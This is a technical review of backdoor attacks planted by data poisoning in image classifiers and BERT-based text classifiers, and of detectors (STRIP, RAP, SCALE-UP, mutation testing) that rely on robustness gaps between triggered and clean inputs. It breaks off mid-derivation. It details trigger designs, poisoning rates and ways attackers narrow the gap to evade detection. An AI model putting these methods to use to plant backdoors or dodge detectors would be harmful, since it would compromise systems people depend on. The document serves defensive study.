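# Robustness gaps between backdoored and clean samples in neural network training

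## What a backdoor is and how the robustness of one input is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The network keeps its normal accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a routine test on clean data does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, in which they add altered examples to the training set and the network learns the behaviour during ordinary training.

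Inputs with the trigger and clean inputs often differ in how much disturbance it takes to change the network's prediction. This difference is the robustness gap. The disturbance can be noise added to the image or small changes to the network's weights. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like could use the gap to find poisoned data by disturbing every example and checking which predictions change. This only works if the defender knows whether triggered or clean inputs are more robust, and researchers disagree about that.

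### Poisoning a training set

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic example of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained on the enlarged set. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

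In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. A training image with the square and the false label is a poisoned sample. A triggered input is any input that carries the trigger, in training or later, so the term also covers the photograph. Training fits the weights directly to the poisoned samples, but the photograph was not in the training data, so a robustness result for poisoned samples may not hold for new triggered inputs, or the reverse.

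The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples, or $|\mathcal{I}_p|/N$ in the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. Experiments on small image datasets often use 10%, but attacks can succeed with far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 face images, a rate below 0.01%, and the model classified over 90% of their triggered inputs as the target class.

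That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) counts only inputs from outside the target class, whereas the formula that Abbasi and colleagues give includes the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, an accurate network with no backdoor would have a success rate of about 10% under that formula, because a tenth of the inputs already belong to the target class.

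The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack. The picture shows a stop sign but the label is false, so anyone who inspects the training set can spot the mismatch. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding triggers only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, explain that this is harder because the network can fit a false label only by using the trigger, whereas it can fit a true label from the content of the image and may not learn the trigger. The attacker wants the network to treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not necessary, because a network that needed the trigger would be less accurate on clean images of that class.

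In their experiments on handwritten digits, the attack's success depended strongly on the poisoning rate. With the digit 4 as target and a faint brightness ramp as trigger, poisoning 20% of the 4s gave a success rate of 23%, and poisoning 30% gave 67%. Because the 4s are one class out of ten, poisoning 30% of them means poisoning about 3% of the whole training set. Clean-label and dirty-label results can only be compared after this conversion.

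### The attacks that recur

Much of the evidence on the robustness gap comes from a few attacks. BadNets pastes a fixed patch onto the image, as in the stop sign example. Blend, one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, mixes a whole second image $k$, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the original $x$ at low opacity $\lambda$, giving $x' = \lambda k + (1-\lambda)x$. SIG, the sinusoidal form of Barni and colleagues' clean-label attack, adds a faint wave $v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$ to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, where $m$ is the image's width, $f$ is the number of cycles and $\Delta$ is the wave's strength.

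*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image along a small, smooth, fixed warping field that people rarely notice, rather than adding a pattern. The Trojan attack, from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), starts with a trained model. It computes a patch that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, then retrains the later layers to tie those neurons to the target class. It needs none of the original training data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes both as attacks in which the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

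In their work on WaNet, Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained on the warped images alone tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. They therefore applied randomly disturbed versions of the warp to a further share of the training images and kept the correct labels. These images are similar to cover samples, which are training examples that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network assigned 99.55% of images with the exact warp to the target class and correctly classified 93.55% of images with a disturbed warp. This training teaches the network not to predict the target class when the trigger is slightly wrong, so a trigger learned this way should be brittle to distortions of the warp, though other backdoors may not be.

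### Four ways to measure one input

Robustness usually describes a model, not an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, score a network with weights $\theta$ by its expected worst-case loss,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $S$ is the set of changes an adversary may make, for instance moving every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The expectation averages over all the data. If one input in a hundred carries a trigger, that average could come out nearly the same whether the triggered inputs are rock-solid or brittle. The robustness gap needs a figure for each input, and there are four common ways to get one.

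**Distance to the decision boundary.** The boundary is the surface on which the network's top class changes, and the distance is the size of the smallest change that crosses it:

$$d(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

For a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ with the boundary at zero, the distance from an input $x$ to the boundary is $d(x) = |w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. An input with a high score can therefore still be close to the boundary if $\|w\|$ is large. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for a nearby input that the network classifies differently.

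**Steps to a flip.** The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed set:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the set. Mądry and colleagues use PGD to attack and train whole models. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure the robustness of a single example, starting from the example itself and recording the first step $k$ at which the prediction changes. For a poisoned sample, $y$ is the target class, so PGD pushes the image away from the attacker's label.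 No pixel moves by more than $\alpha$ in a step, so if the prediction changes after $k$ steps, the boundary lies within $k\alpha$ per pixel. It could lie closer, because PGD may not take the shortest path. If the boundary lies beyond $\varepsilon$, the prediction never changes, however many steps PGD takes.

**Divergence under noise.** Here the researcher adds random noise $\eta$ and compares the class probabilities before and after, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

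$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

Measuring confidence under random noise can detect a loss of confidence well before the predicted class changes. STRIP, an early detector of triggered inputs, uses a related measure. It perturbs the input and measures the entropy of the output, on the assumption that a prediction that stays confident under perturbation is suspect. However, random noise rarely moves an input directly toward the decision boundary, so a prediction can remain stable under noise even when a small, well-chosen change would flip it.

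**Stability under changed weights** is how consistently a network's prediction for a fixed image stays the same when the network's weights change. One natural measure is the share of small random weight changes $\Delta\theta$ for which $f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x) = f_\theta(x)$. The changes can also be adversarial. Wu and colleagues base a defence, adversarial neuron pruning, on the finding that backdoor neurons are more sensitive to adversarial weight changes than other neurons are. That finding concerns weights, so it doesn't show how a triggered image will respond to altered pixels.

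Learning speed is also distinct from robustness. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), a training method that resists poisoning, sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training as probable poison. A low loss at that point means that the network fitted the example's label quickly, but it does not determine how far the example lies from the decision boundary, then or at the end of training.

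### A two-feature example

A network with two inputs shows how the same backdoor can look robust or fragile. The inputs are the content of the image, $c$, and the amount of trigger in it, $t$. The target-class score is $c + 4t$, and the network predicts the target class when the score is above zero. A clean image with $c = -1$ and $t = 0$ scores $-1$, so the network correctly doesn't predict the target class. Adding the full trigger ($t = 1$) raises the score to 3, so the network now predicts the target class.

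The length of the weight vector $(1, 4)$ is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so the clean image is $1/4.12 \approx 0.24$ from the boundary and the triggered image is $3/4.12 \approx 0.73$ from it. The same arithmetic gives the other measures.

| What flips the prediction | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible change | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Change in content alone | 1 | 3 |
| Change in trigger alone | add 0.25 | remove 0.75 |
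| PGD steps of size 0.07 | 3 | 9 |
| Share of random noise draws that flip it (standard deviation 0.3 on each feature) | 21% | 0.8% |
| Cut in the trigger's weight | no cut suffices | more than three quarters |

The triggered image is more robust by every measure that disturbs the input. But suppose a blur removes 80% of the trigger and leaves the content unchanged. The triggered image's score falls to $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$ and its prediction flips, while the clean image has no trigger to lose, so its score stays the same. Erasing more than three quarters of the trigger is a numerically large change, but a single crop or blur may be enough to do it. Changing the weights can have the same effect. In the last row of the table, pruning the trigger's connection flips the triggered image's prediction and leaves the clean image's score unchanged.

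The gap also depends on the strength of the backdoor and the choice of clean image. If the weight is $w$ instead of 4, the triggered image scores $w - 1$. The attack succeeds on this image when $w$ exceeds 1, but the triggered image lies farther from the boundary than the clean one only when $w$ exceeds 2. At $w = 1.5$, the backdoor works, but the triggered image is half as far from the boundary as its clean counterpart (0.28 against 0.55). With the original weight of 4, a clean member of the target class with $c = 3$ scores 3 and lies exactly as far from the boundary as the triggered image.

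A real network is not linear, and its gradient differs from one input to the next, so these numbers prove nothing about real attacks. But they show that the three views in the literature need not contradict each other. The first view, which researchers originally argued for text classifiers, is that training makes triggered inputs more robust than clean ones. The second is that triggered inputs are less robust, and some defences screen training data for examples whose outputs shift under simple image transformations. The third is that the gap is characteristic of strong attacks rather than backdoors in general.

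An attack can evidently be strong, in the sense of having a high success rate, without producing a visible gap, at least in STRIP entropy. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) plants a SIG backdoor through specially selected training images. This selection gave higher attack success rates than a random choice in a pruning test, but the STRIP entropies of triggered and clean images still looked alike. The views therefore differ on which disturbance counts, how to define an attack's strength, when in training the gap opens, and whether a result from one architecture or task holds in another.

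## The view that training makes triggers robust, first argued for text classifiers

An attacker usually wants the trigger to work whatever else the input contains. On the first view, training for this goal is enough to make triggered inputs robust. The network learns to predict the target class whenever it detects the trigger, so changes to the rest of the input make little difference. A clean prediction depends on content that a disturbance can damage. A detector for images used this difference in robustness two years before researchers made this argument.

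### Overlaying other images on the input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed a test that a defender can run on each image as it arrives. It needs a small set of clean images and the network's class probabilities, but no access to the weights or the training data. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ different clean images, one at a time, and runs the network on each blend. The score is the average entropy of the predictions,

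$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. A low $H$ marks the image as suspect. In one example, the network read a handwritten 8 as various digits once other digits lay over it. With a small square in the corner as the trigger, it read the same 8 as a 7, the target class, under every overlay.

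$H$ averages the uncertainty of each prediction separately, so it would be close to zero even if the network confidently predicted a different class for every blend. Strictly, STRIP tests whether the network stays confident under the overlay, although Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes.

To set the threshold, the defender computes the entropy $H$ for clean images, fits a normal distribution, and picks the value below which, say, 1% of clean images fall. This 1% is the false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. At a 1% false rejection rate, Gao and colleagues found a false acceptance rate of 1.85% for the square trigger on handwritten digits, and 0% for four other combinations of trigger and dataset. With one trigger on CIFAR-10, the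 lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below $10^{-8}$.

However, two of their other experiments show that a backdoor can work without this kind of robustness. In one, the trigger was meant to work only on some classes, and cover samples were added for the rest. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from the chosen classes, but on only 12.4% of triggered images of trucks, which were not among them. The network's output now depended on the content of the image as well as the trigger, and Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against such attacks. In the other experiment, they overlaid clean images on each poisoned sample, gave the blends random labels, and added them to the training set. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, while the entropies of triggered and clean images became similar. A defender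 could still notice that something was wrong, because clean images now had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes.

STRIP's later results vary widely between attacks. In one set of tests in *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, STRIP flagged 98.5% of BadNets images, 94.3% of SIG images and 84.4% of Blend images, but only 33.1% of Trojan images and 13.3% of WaNet images. In the WaNet test, it flagged a larger share of clean images (29.9%), so the warped images were, if anything, less stable than clean ones. This fits Nguyen and Tran's use of disturbed warps in training.

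### Backdoor training as adversarial training on the trigger

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, gave a reason why training should produce the gap. They write the attacker's goal as choosing weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta, t + x, y_T)\big],$$

where $t + x$ is the text $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, $y_T$ is the target class, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gets. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean texts and the second makes the trigger work. Because the attacker wants the trigger to succeed on every text, Yang and colleagues then replace the average in the second term with the worst case:

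$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda \max_{x} L(\theta, t + x, y_T).$$

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a model withstand small malicious changes, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The second terms of these last two objectives have the same form, with the parts in different roles.

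| | Adversarial training | Backdoor training |
|---|---|---|
| What must keep its label | each training example $x$ | the trigger $t$ |
| The label it must keep | the correct label $y$ | the target class $y_T$ |
| What training adds to it | a small change $\delta$ | a whole text $x$ |
| Where the addition comes from | a search for the worst case | the training data |

On this view, the trigger acts as the training example, and the negative review around it acts as noise much larger than the small changes used in ordinary adversarial training. If the network has learned to predict "positive" whenever the trigger appears in a negative review, adding one more word should hardly change its prediction. Another argument, based on kernel regression, leads to a similar conclusion for images.

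Yang and colleagues tested how well a trigger works outside real reviews, using two backdoored models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", and the target class was "positive". They inserted "cf" into Wikipedia passages and strings of random words. Both models assigned 99.99% of triggered reviews to the target class, and the weaker model still assigned 99.56% of the random strings to it. The trigger therefore still worked in kinds of text that neither model had been trained on.

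The analogy has other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues call the first two objectives equivalent, but that holds only if the attack can succeed on essentially every text. Suppose the loss is 0.01 on 99 triggered texts and 5 on one more. The average is about 0.06, which looks like a successful attack, but the worst case is 5. Their backdoored models for IMDB film reviews failed on nearly 4% of triggered reviews, so the worst case was far from solved.

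Ordinary poisoning also uses texts as they come, whereas adversarial training searches for the most damaging change and trains on it. The poisoned network is therefore trained to ignore typical reviews, but not a word chosen to cancel the trigger. Adding random words doesn't test whether it can ignore such a word, for the same reason that random noise is a weak test of an image's distance from the decision boundary.

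Each poisoned training sample contains the whole trigger, so the training objective does not directly reward the model for keeping its prediction when part of the trigger is missing.

Finally, the analogy concerns only the backdoored texts, but the gap also depends on how robust the clean texts are. Nothing in the attacker's objective makes clean texts fragile. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also apply adversarial training to clean samples to bring the two groups closer together, and later work found that attackers can narrow the gap.

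### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues support the argument with a theorem for two-class tasks. It gives a condition under which some word, when added, lowers the target-class probability by at least $\delta$ for every clean text in the target class, but by less than $\delta$ for every triggered text. The proof treats the word as a small continuous change to the input.

The main assumption is that the trigger works on every text that the model would otherwise place outside the target class, including slightly altered ones. If the target-class probability of a triggered text fell steeply in some direction, a small step in that direction would take it below one half, and the trigger would fail on the resulting text. The assumption rules this out, so the slope at triggered texts must stay under a certain limit.

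That limit is looser than it sounds. Let $G$ be the steepest slope of the target-class probability at any clean text from the other class, and let $s < \tfrac12$ be the highest target-class probability among those texts. Let $a$ be the highest target-class probability among triggered texts, minus one quarter. If $\sigma$ is the size of the added word, the theorem's condition works out as

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma} > \frac{4aG}{\tfrac12 - s}.$$

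For a near-perfect attack, $a$ is about $\tfrac34$, so the right-hand side is at least $6G$. The word must therefore lower the probability of clean target-class texts at more than six times the steepest rate at clean texts of the other class. Yang and colleagues think this condition is easy to satisfy, because researchers have found short strings of words that fool a text classifier on almost any input. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how fragile clean texts are and doesn't follow from backdoor training.

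The theorem also assumes that the trigger is reliable, so it does not show that training makes it reliable. This assumption matters in practice. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) shows a clear entropy gap between backdoored and clean samples under STRIP when the attack success rate is high, but heavy overlap when it is low.

### How RAP uses an extra word

The detector that Yang and colleagues built from this argument is also called RAP, for robustness-aware perturbation. The defender has a model from an untrusted source and a small set of clean texts, and chooses a class to protect that an attacker is likely to target, such as "positive" for reviews or "inoffensive" for comments. If no class stands out, the defender can repeat the procedure for each one.

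First, the defender picks a rare word $\hat t$ and trains only its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network. All other weights stay fixed. For a clean text $x$ in the protected class, let $d(x)$ be the fall in that class's probability when $\hat t$ goes in at the start of the text. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda\,\max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - d(x)) + \max(0,\; d(x) - c_{\text{up}})\Big],$$

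with $c_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, $c_{\text{up}} = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. The loss is zero when the word lowers the probability of every clean text by between 0.1 and 0.3. The upper limit is there because a stronger word might lower the probability of triggered texts too.

The defender then sets the threshold at a low percentile of the falls in probability for the clean texts. With 1,000 clean texts and a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold would be roughly the tenth-smallest fall. When the model assigns a new text to the protected class, the defender inserts the word and runs the model again. If the probability falls by less than the threshold, RAP flags the text as triggered. This takes two runs of the model per text, compared with 21 for STRIP as Yang and colleagues configured it.

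The defender trains the word only to disrupt the classification of clean texts, because the trigger is unknown. RAP therefore shows that a disturbance designed for clean texts transfers poorly to triggered texts. It does not show how far a triggered text lies from the decision boundary, since a word designed to cancel the trigger might not need to be any stronger than the one that disrupts clean texts.

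### Results on five text datasets

Yang and colleagues tested RAP on BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, so the results don't cover models that generate text. They used IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews for sentiment, and comments from Twitter and Jigsaw for toxicity. One attack inserted a rare word as the trigger and another inserted a sentence, such as "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing." A third, embedding poisoning, also used a rare word but changed only that word's embedding. In each case they poisoned 10% of the training texts outside the target class, and every attack success rate was above 95%.

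Yang and colleagues compared RAP with a text version of STRIP, which replaces random words instead of overlaying images. Gao and other colleagues had introduced this version in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) and reported an average false acceptance rate of 1.1% on text at a false rejection rate of 3%. The table gives the false acceptance rates that Yang and colleagues measured, in per cent, with RAP first and STRIP second. They set both thresholds for a false rejection rate of 1%, and the actual rates on test data ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%.

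| Dataset | Sentence trigger | Rare-word trigger | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1.35 / 27.78 | 0.20 / 3.88 | 0.52 / 1.12 |
| Yelp | 0.07 / 31.02 | 0.00 / 31.38 | 0.02 / 48.01 |
| Amazon | 0.00 / 1.37 | 0.01 / 5.08 | 0.07 / 23.04 |
| Twitter | 0.03 / 29.85 | 0.00 / 10.75 | 0.18 / 87.89 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 82.81 | 0.00 / 72.84 | 9.67 / 68.82 |

RAP missed less than 1.4% of triggered texts in all but one case. These rates count only texts that the model assigned to the protected class, so they leave out triggered texts on which the attack failed, and those are presumably the least robust.

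STRIP's poor results come from the same backdoored models. Yang and colleagues explain that the earlier work on text assumed several trigger words per input, whereas they inserted one word or one sentence. If STRIP replaces a single trigger word, the trigger can no longer keep the prediction stable. On Jigsaw, STRIP's best setting replaced 60–70% of the words, so it usually removed a single-word trigger. The prediction for the same triggered text can therefore be very stable when a defender adds a word but unstable when the defender replaces words. Both results fit the argument from training, which implies robustness only while the trigger is intact.

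The gap also persisted after further training. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data from another dataset, RAP's false acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 8.9%. For these tests, they had lowered $c_{\text{low}}$ to 0.05 and $c_{\text{up}}$ to 0.2 because they expected fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor.

If training is what makes a trigger robust, a backdoor that an attacker plants without training might lack the robustness gap. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It describes a backdoor for transformer models that needs no retraining, and RAP accepted more than 69% of its triggered texts as clean. But the attack also differs from data poisoning in other ways, so the lack of training may not explain the result.

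### Disturbing the model instead of the text

Robustness can also be measured by changing the network's weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made random changes (mutations) to a network and found that adversarial inputs changed class more readily than normal ones. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, found the reverse for triggered images. They made 100 copies of each network with noise added to the weights of the fully connected layers. When the noise was strong enough to change the predictions for most clean images, most triggered images stayed in the target class.

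The separation was useful but incomplete. Jin and colleagues report an AUC of between 0.81 and 0.97 on four backdoored models. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so chance would give 0.5. Some triggered images lay close enough to the decision boundary to flip along with the clean ones.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, carried the idea over to text. They tried five kinds of mutation on the linear units of BERT's encoder layers:

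- Gaussian fuzzing adds random noise to weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights that feed into a neuron.
- Neuron effect block sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero.
- Neuron activation inverse flips the sign of a neuron's output before the activation function.
- Neuron switch makes two neurons in a layer trade places.

Each mutation affected 3%, 5% or 7% of the weights or neurons. The units contain about 83,000 neurons, so a 5% neuron mutation alters roughly 4,150. Disturbance is the absolute difference in predicted probability between the original model and its mutated copy, or mutant.

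Wei and colleagues took 100 clean and 100 triggered IMDB reviews and made 100 mutants of a backdoored model by flipping neuron outputs. For each review, they added up the changes over all the mutants. The totals were much higher for clean reviews, and a simple threshold could separate the two groups. This is the most direct evidence in their work that triggered texts are more robust to changed weights, though it comes from one dataset and one kind of mutation.

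Their full detector provides weaker evidence about direction. The defender retrains the suspect model with their own trigger, makes 100 mutants, and records each text's changes as a list of 100 numbers. A small network then learns to separate clean from triggered texts using these lists, in the hope that the attacker's trigger behaves like the defender's. It detected 89–100% of triggered texts across three datasets and three types of trigger, with false positive rates of 2–18%. But the network can use any difference between the groups, whether triggered texts change less, more or in a different pattern, so its high accuracy does not establish that the triggered texts were more robust.

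Detection also depended heavily on the kind of mutation. For triggers made of ordinary words on IMDB, the detector caught 96% of triggered texts when the outputs of 5% of neurons were flipped, but no more than 36% when Gaussian noise was added to the weights. The gap may have been small under Gaussian noise, or the detector's training on one trigger may have failed to transfer to another.

Wei and colleagues also tested RAP against the same attacks, and their results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. RAP detected only 3–6% of the word and sentence triggers at a false positive rate of about 5%, which is no better than chance. This may be because the attacks were newer and subtler. However, for word triggers, RAP's detection rate equalled its false positive rate to two decimal places on all three datasets. That would be a strange coincidence, since the two rates are measured on separate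 groups of texts, so it is also possible that Wei and colleagues ran or scored RAP incorrectly.

### Do clean texts depend on more neurons?

Wei and colleagues explain the gap by the number of neurons involved. They suggest that a few neurons learn to recognise the trigger and can determine the prediction alone, whereas a clean prediction depends on many more. Random mutations would then usually miss the backdoor neurons but always hit some of those behind a clean prediction. They assumed this without testing it, and they report no count of the neurons behind either kind of prediction. The IMDB comparison shows only that predictions for clean texts changed more.

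The explanation is also incomplete. Suppose a prediction has total support $S$, spread evenly over $k$ neurons, and a mutation silences each neuron with probability $r$. The average loss of support is $rS$ for any $k$, but the loss varies more from one mutant to the next when $k$ is small, with a standard deviation of $S\sqrt{r(1-r)/k}$. At $r = 0.05$, a prediction that depends on four neurons loses no support in 81% of mutants and at least a quarter of it in the rest, while one that depends on 400 neurons loses about 5% in nearly every mutant. In this simple model, relying on fewer neurons doesn't reduce the total loss over 100 mutants. Triggered texts would change less if they also had a large margin, meaning much more support than the prediction needed.

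Jin and colleagues had already found a case in which having few backdoor neurons seemed to make triggers less robust. They applied dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and found that triggered images were less sensitive than clean ones for traffic signs and faces. For handwritten digits, triggered images were as sensitive as clean ones. Jin and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the digit network, in which the backdoor had compromised only a few neurons. The two groups use the same supposed fact, that a backdoor occupies few neurons, to explain opposite results.

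## Prediction consistency under scaling and noise, and the kernel-regression argument for it

Counting backdoor neurons doesn't settle whether triggered inputs should be more robust. Another argument is that a triggered image resembles the poisoned training samples, which all have the same label, so a network that predicts by similarity should keep predicting that label even if the image changes somewhat. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a theorem to explain how brightening triggered images affects their predictions. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other perturbations.

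### Multiplying every pixel

SCALE-UP is a detector for a defender who can query a model but sees only the predicted class. The defender multiplies all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, resets any value above the maximum of 1 to 1, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. If $C(x)$ is the predicted class of image $x$ and $S$ is the set of multipliers, the score is

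$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. An image that keeps its class under four of the five multipliers scores 0.8, and a score above the defender's threshold marks the image as suspect.

The idea came from earlier evidence that brightening a trigger doesn't weaken an attack and can strengthen it. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so they have to brighten the whole image. Guo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with two attacks, BadNets and ISSBA, the second of which hides a different invisible pattern in each image. In a network without a backdoor, brightening lowered the confidence in the original class for clean and triggered images alike. In the backdoored networks, confidence fell for clean images but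 stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. The stability therefore came from training on poisoned samples, not from how the triggered images look.

Across six attacks, SCALE-UP reached an average AUC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On WaNet images in CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.918, while STRIP did no better than chance (0.475).

Guo and colleagues also replaced the multiplication with random noise of increasing strength. The AUC stayed high for BadNets (0.939) but fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. For these two attacks, triggered images were more stable than clean ones under brightening but not under noise. Guo and colleagues suspect that faint triggers spread over the whole image are less robust, though they have no theory for it.

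An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can remove the gap under brightening. Guo and colleagues added a training term that penalises the network for assigning brightened poisoned images to the target class, and SCALE-UP's AUC dropped to 0.467. However, weak random noise sharply reduced the modified attack's success rate but barely affected the ordinary attack.

### When brightening destroys the trigger

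Published criticism of SCALE-UP has focused more on the brightening step than on the theorem. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces many failures to the cap on pixel values. Suppose an attacker blends a black-and-white cartoon at 20% opacity into a grey area with value 0.5. The pixels become 0.6 where the cartoon is white and 0.4 where it is black. Multiplying by 3 takes both above the cap of 1, so they become identical and the pattern disappears. Clean images of dark objects have the opposite problem, because a dark shape can survive the multiplication and the network still recognises it.

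In their tests on Blend, Pal and colleagues could not distinguish the SPC scores of triggered and clean images. To fix this, they darken the image slightly and mask out everything except the part that seems to drive the prediction, then scale the result. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, raise the same objection for a white square, which vanishes when brightening turns its surroundings white. In their tests on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an AUC of 0.672 for WaNet, far below the original result.

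The dataset also affects how well SCALE-UP works. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it to search for poisoned samples in training sets with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the percentages of poisoned and clean samples that SCALE-UP flagged, in that order. Label-Consistent is a clean-label attack, and the traffic signs come from GTSRB, a set of German road-sign photographs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
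|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 20.5 | 100 / 34.4 |
| Label-Consistent | 88.9 / 23.7 | 99.8 / 36.2 |
| Blend | 93.9 / 24.4 | 28.6 / 33.7 |
| Trojan | 92.1 / 22.7 | 11.3 / 34.5 |
| WaNet | 86.9 / 25.1 | 12.9 / 30.6 |
| ISSBA | 93.9 / 29.0 | 58.4 / 33.9 |

On traffic signs, SCALE-UP flagged a smaller share of poisoned samples than clean ones for Blend, Trojan and WaNet, reversing the gap. Guo and colleagues had warned that their method might fail on this dataset, and guessed that networks overfit clean images when a task is simple. Such overfitting could explain the rise in false alarms, but not the larger change, which is that poisoned samples became much less stable.

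### The kernel-regression argument

The theorem replaces the network with a simple formula that predicts by similarity. Suppose the training set has $N_b$ clean images $x_i$ and $N_p$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all labelled with the target class. The similarity of an input $z$ to a training image $x$ is

$$Q(z, x) = e^{-2\gamma\|z - x\|^2},$$

which equals 1 for identical images and shrinks towards 0 as they grow apart. The constant $\gamma > 0$ sets how fast it shrinks. The predicted probability of the target class is then the share of total similarity that comes from training images with the target label:

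$$\phi(z) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} Q(z, x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} Q(z, x'_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} Q(z, x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} Q(z, x'_j)},$$

where $T$ is the set of clean images in the target class.

A triggered image is $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t$. Here $t$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pu and colleagues add a perturbation $\delta$ and ask when $\phi(x'+\delta)$ is at least one half. Leaving the set $T$ out of the numerator can only lower $\phi$, so it is enough that

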